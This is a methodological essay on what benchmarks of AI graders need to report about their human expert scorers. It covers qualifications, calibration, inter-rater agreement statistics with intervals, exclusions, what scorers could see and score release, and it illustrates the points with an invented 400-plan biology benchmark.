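*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models with 29 experts. Only 16.0% of the benchmark papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and 53.4% offered evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to. Only 13.0% used human ratings and 17.1% used AI graders, so these figures describe benchmarks in general.

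Bean and colleagues' account of their own coding is a good model. Two reviewers coded a random sample of 46 papers, and their agreement, measured by a form of kappa, averaged 0.52 across 30 questions. That is only moderate, but reporting it along with the sample's size and selection lets readers judge how much to trust the codes.

### What the existing frameworks cover

*Datasheets for Datasets*, by Timnit Gebru and colleagues (2021), is an early and influential attempt to standardise such accounts through a set of questions that creators answer when they publish a dataset. According to Klie and colleagues, this and similar templates mostly cover bias, annotators' backgrounds, intended use and the origin of the data, rather than quality control.

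Newer frameworks deal with AI graders. *LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, September 2026) lists 45 questions for people who use a model as a judge. They cover the grader thoroughly. Users record its version, settings, prompt and cost, how they turn its output into a score, which alternatives they tried and what harm a wrong result could do.

Two of the questions are about how users created their test set and how they evaluate the grader, so a careful team could describe its experts there. Another is about the limitations of the evaluation, including anything users left out of the analysis. But no question is specifically about who gave the human scores, how many answers had two scorers, or how well those scorers agreed.

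A team could therefore answer all 45 questions and report a correlation of 0.60 with human scores without revealing how reliable those scores are. If the human scores had a reliability of 0.40, even a perfect grader would reach a correlation of only 0.63 by the attenuation formula, so 0.60 would be excellent. With a reliability of 0.90, the limit would be 0.95 and 0.60 would be mediocre.

Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, propose a "Judge Datasheet" that needs no human scores. They test a grader on three kinds of pairs:

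- Empty or identical answers, where the grader should declare a tie.
- Equally good answers with different wording, shown in both orders. A grader that picks the same position both times is responding to the order.
- Answers that contain different numbers of required elements, where the more complete answer should win.

Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, picked a winner in 67% of the empty or identical pairs. On equally good answers, it chose the same position in both orders 97% of the time. Qwen2.5-32B did much better but still picked a winner in 26% of the judgments on equally good answers. A stricter instruction about ties reduced this to zero, but the rate at which the model recognised a one-element advantage fell from 94% to 50%.

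These models are old, but the tests would work on any grader and reveal faults without relying on an expert's opinion. For the same reason, a completed Judge Datasheet contains nothing about expert scores.

Rao and Callison-Burch offer an eleven-item checklist for agreement statistics, based partly on an audit of 24 AI-grader papers. They recommend publishing the full table of matches and mismatches, because kappa, correlation and accuracy can't show whether a grader is too strict or too lenient. Researchers should also report how often the grader declined to judge, since a kappa of 0.7 means something different if the grader skipped 40% of the answers than if it skipped 5%.

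The overall kappa also depends on how researchers combine criteria. In Rao and Callison-Burch's example, a common criterion has a kappa of 0.9 and a rare one has 0.2. Pooling all the verdicts gives about 0.85, but averaging the two kappas gives 0.55. Rao and Callison-Burch acknowledge that their checklist assumes reliable human labels.

Kunilovskaya and colleagues come closest to covering expert scores in their recommendations. They want researchers to report the annotators' recruitment, number, training, expertise and pay, as well as the guidelines and quality control, for every annotation task. Their scoring system for papers also counts agreement and adjudication whenever a task has more than one annotator.

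| Topic | Kunilovskaya and colleagues | Chehbouni and colleagues | Usami and colleagues | Rao and Callison-Burch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who gave the human scores | yes | no | no | no |
| Training of human scorers | yes | no | no | no |
| Agreement between human scorers | yes | no | no | no |
| Excluded data | yes | yes, as a limitation | no | ties, abstentions and invalid outputs |
| AI grader's version and prompt | left to future standards | yes | effect of the tie instruction | no |
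| AI grader's errors | no | general questions | yes, on constructed pairs | yes, against human labels |

A grader benchmark needs to describe both the experts and the grader, so its organisers would have to combine several of these frameworks. They would also need to add details that none of the frameworks requires, such as how they chose which answers to double-score.

### The facts a reader needs

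A benchmark should first report how many experts scored the answers, what qualified them, how the organisers found them and whether they had helped to write the rubric. People who wrote a rubric together will probably agree on it more than outsiders would. The benchmark should also report how the organisers assigned answers to experts. If each expert scored a different model's answers, readers can't tell whether low scores come from a strict expert or a weak model.

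For calibration, the organisers should report the number of practice rounds, whether practice answers ended up in the benchmark, and every change to the rubric. Suppose they add a deduction for missing controls after experts have scored 150 of 400 answers. Unless someone rescores those 150, two answers with the same fault can have different reference scores.

The share of answers that were scored twice is informative only if the benchmark also reports how those answers were chosen. ProofBench's agreement figure, for instance, came from a sample with no Putnam problems.

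Organisers should also report how consistently each expert scores the same answer twice. *Rating Roulette* (2025) describes such data as completely missing from existing benchmarks. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) did collect them, using five repeated questions. Five questions can still miss an inconsistent expert, since someone who repeats a score only 70% of the time has a 17% chance of matching on all five.

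A benchmark should report agreement calculated from the experts' original scores, before any discussion. In *The BD-LSC Dataset* (2026), two annotators independently labelled every sentence, and the researchers calculated kappa before anyone resolved the disagreements. The kappa values, 0.86 to 0.92 across three periods, therefore measure how well the annotators agreed on their own.

A benchmark should report more than raw agreement. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 AI judges and concluded that exact-match agreement systematically overstates how well a judge can tell answers apart. But measures that correct for chance can be unstable when one label is rare. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) describes four studies in which fewer than 14% of labels were positive. Raw agreement was above 85%, but alpha, which corrects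 for chance, was below 0.45.

Alpha can be unstable. Suppose two experts each pass four of 100 answers, with only two answers in common. They agree on 96% of the answers and have an alpha of 0.48. If one expert changes a single fail to a pass, matching the other, agreement rises to 97% and alpha to 0.65. Organisers should therefore report how often each score occurs and give an interval for every agreement figure.

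The bootstrap is a practical way to calculate an interval. A program draws a new sample of the same size from the scored answers, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the statistic. It does this thousands of times and reports the range containing the middle 95% of the results. *M-GATE* (2026) used 5,000 such samples for the correlation between human and AI scores. If several answers share a question, the program should draw whole questions with all their answers.

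Readers need to know the rules for exclusions, when the organisers fixed them, and how many scores, experts and answers they removed at each step. Filtering can inflate agreement, and readers can use the counts to work out how much it could have changed a result. If the organisers drop 50 of 500 answers and a grader is right on 90% of the rest, its accuracy on the full set is between 81% and 91%. Reporting results with and without the exclusions would show the actual difference.

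A benchmark should also report what the experts could see while they scored. In *Tiny Moves* (2026), human raters had the same instructions as the AI grader but couldn't see its judgments or each other's labels. If the paper hadn't reported this, a reader couldn't rule out that the raters had copied the grader.

The rule that turns expert scores into a reference score can change the results as much as the scores themselves. *Tiny Moves* counted an error only if both raters flagged it. If each rater independently finds 70% of the errors, this rule captures 49% of them. Counting an error when either rater flags it would capture 91%, but would also let in more false alarms. A grader that finds every error would look far too strict under the first rule.

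Organisers should release the individual scores, with a code for each expert. Other researchers can then try a different rule, correct for differences in how severely experts score, or check the agreement figures. They can also see where experts disagreed, which matters if, as Guerdan and colleagues argue, several ratings of the same answer can be reasonable.

### An example

A complete account can be short. The following example describes an invented benchmark of 400 laboratory plans, written by five AI models in response to 80 questions and scored from 0 to 7.

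- Scorers: six biologists with doctorates, recruited by open advertisement. None wrote the rubric.
- Calibration: two rounds of 20 plans, kept out of the benchmark. Three rubric changes after round one.
- Double scoring: 120 plans, covering all answers to 24 randomly chosen questions.
- Agreement before discussion: weighted kappa 0.71 (95% interval 0.58–0.81), from all original scores.
- Exclusions: rules fixed before scoring. Of 520 scores, organisers removed 60 from an expert who failed hidden checks and five typing errors. Other experts replaced all 65.
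- Effect of exclusions: the best grader's kappa with the reference scores is 0.68, or 0.66 without exclusions.
- Visible to experts: question, plan and rubric. No model names, AI scores or colleagues' scores.
- Reference scores: average of two scores, or the single score. A third expert decided gaps above two points (11 plans).
- Release: individual scores for 300 plans, with expert codes. The other 100 plans stay private.

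If the organisers left out any of these lines, readers could no longer check some of the conclusions.

| Missing line | What readers can't check |
|---|---|
| Scorers | Whether the experts could recognise a flawed experiment, or agreed because they had written the rubric together |
| Calibration | Whether the 40 practice plans are among the 120 double-scored ones, in which case experts had already discussed a third of the plans behind the 0.71 |
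| Double scoring | Whether the 0.71 also applies to the 280 plans with one scorer, since the organisers might have picked easy plans for double scoring |
| Agreement | Whether the best grader's 0.68 is close to the experts' level (if they reach 0.71) or far below it (if they reach 0.90) |
| Exclusions | Whether the organisers removed an expert for failing the checks or for spoiling the results |
| Effect of exclusions | Whether a grader that leads by 0.01 would still lead with the original scores |
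| Visible to experts | Whether the experts copied the grader. If they match it on half of the plans unaided but copy it on a fifth of all plans, they match it on 60% |
| Reference scores | Whether a grader's 4 is exactly right for a plan with expert scores of 2 and 6, as it is under averaging, or two points off because a third expert chose one of the two |
| Release | Whether the 0.71 is correct, and how severe each expert was |

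Leaving out part of a line can also mislead readers. An interval from 0.58 to 0.81 is too wide to show that the grader's 0.68 is worse than the experts' 0.71, but without the interval, readers might conclude that the grader is slightly worse. Without the words "before discussion", they couldn't tell whether the 0.71 came from independent scores or from scores the experts had already reconciled.

### Costs and objections

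Reporting takes little work if the organisers keep records as they go. Rao and Callison-Burch note that their checklist needs only counts that any validation already produces. The extra scoring takes more time. If scoring one plan in the example takes half an hour, the first scores take 200 hours and the second scores for 120 plans add another 60.

Careful expert work can be costly even when the material is short. Kunilovskaya and colleagues estimate that coding and adjudicating 72 annotation tasks by hand cost about €6,300 in staff time, or nearly €90 per task. A project with little money can double-score fewer answers and report agreement with a wide interval, which is still much more useful to a reader than no agreement figure.

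Experts' privacy is a more serious objection. In a panel of six biologists, a degree, a speciality and a university may be enough to identify someone, and the released scores would then show how often that person was wrong. Organisers can describe qualifications for the panel as a whole, label individual scores with random codes and get the experts' consent before scoring starts. Even with codes, colleagues may guess which expert failed the hidden checks in the example.

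How much personal information a benchmark should report about its experts depends on the task. Kunilovskaya and colleagues recommend reporting annotators' age, gender, nationality and politics where these could affect judgments, as with hate speech. They also warn against collecting sensitive data without need. For a mathematical proof, readers mainly need to know the experts' training.

Releasing scores also makes it easier to cheat, because developers can train a grader on the published test answers. The data may end up in a model's training set by accident, too. The organisers can keep part of the benchmark private, run graders on that part themselves and publish only summary statistics for it.

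Comparing a grader's results on the public and private parts can reveal leakage, but only if the effect is large. For a grader with 80% accuracy, the 95% interval for the difference in accuracy between 300 public and 100 private answers extends about 9 percentage points either way. The interval is wider if answers share questions. A larger private part would make the check more sensitive but leave other researchers with fewer scores to examine.

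Critics can also object that people may fill in checklists without changing what they do. In 2022 the Association for Computational Linguistics, which runs the main conferences on language research, introduced a checklist that includes questions on annotation. Kunilovskaya and colleagues found no evidence that it produced a substantial immediate improvement in reporting. Reporting had improved steadily from 2018 to 2021. It improved modestly in 2022 and then more slowly than before.

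This is a good reason not to expect much from a form alone, though it doesn't prove the checklist was useless. NeurIPS, another large conference, had introduced a similar checklist in 2021, which may have raised awareness earlier, and nobody knows how reporting would have developed without either checklist.

Asking organisers for numbers and files instead of yes-or-no answers would make it harder for them to comply without doing the work. They could answer "yes" to "Were the experts trained?" whether they sent a short email or ran three practice rounds. They could instead be asked to report the number of practice answers, the agreement in each round and both versions of the rubric. Organisers could still invent the figures, but if they release the individual scores, other researchers can recalculate many of them.
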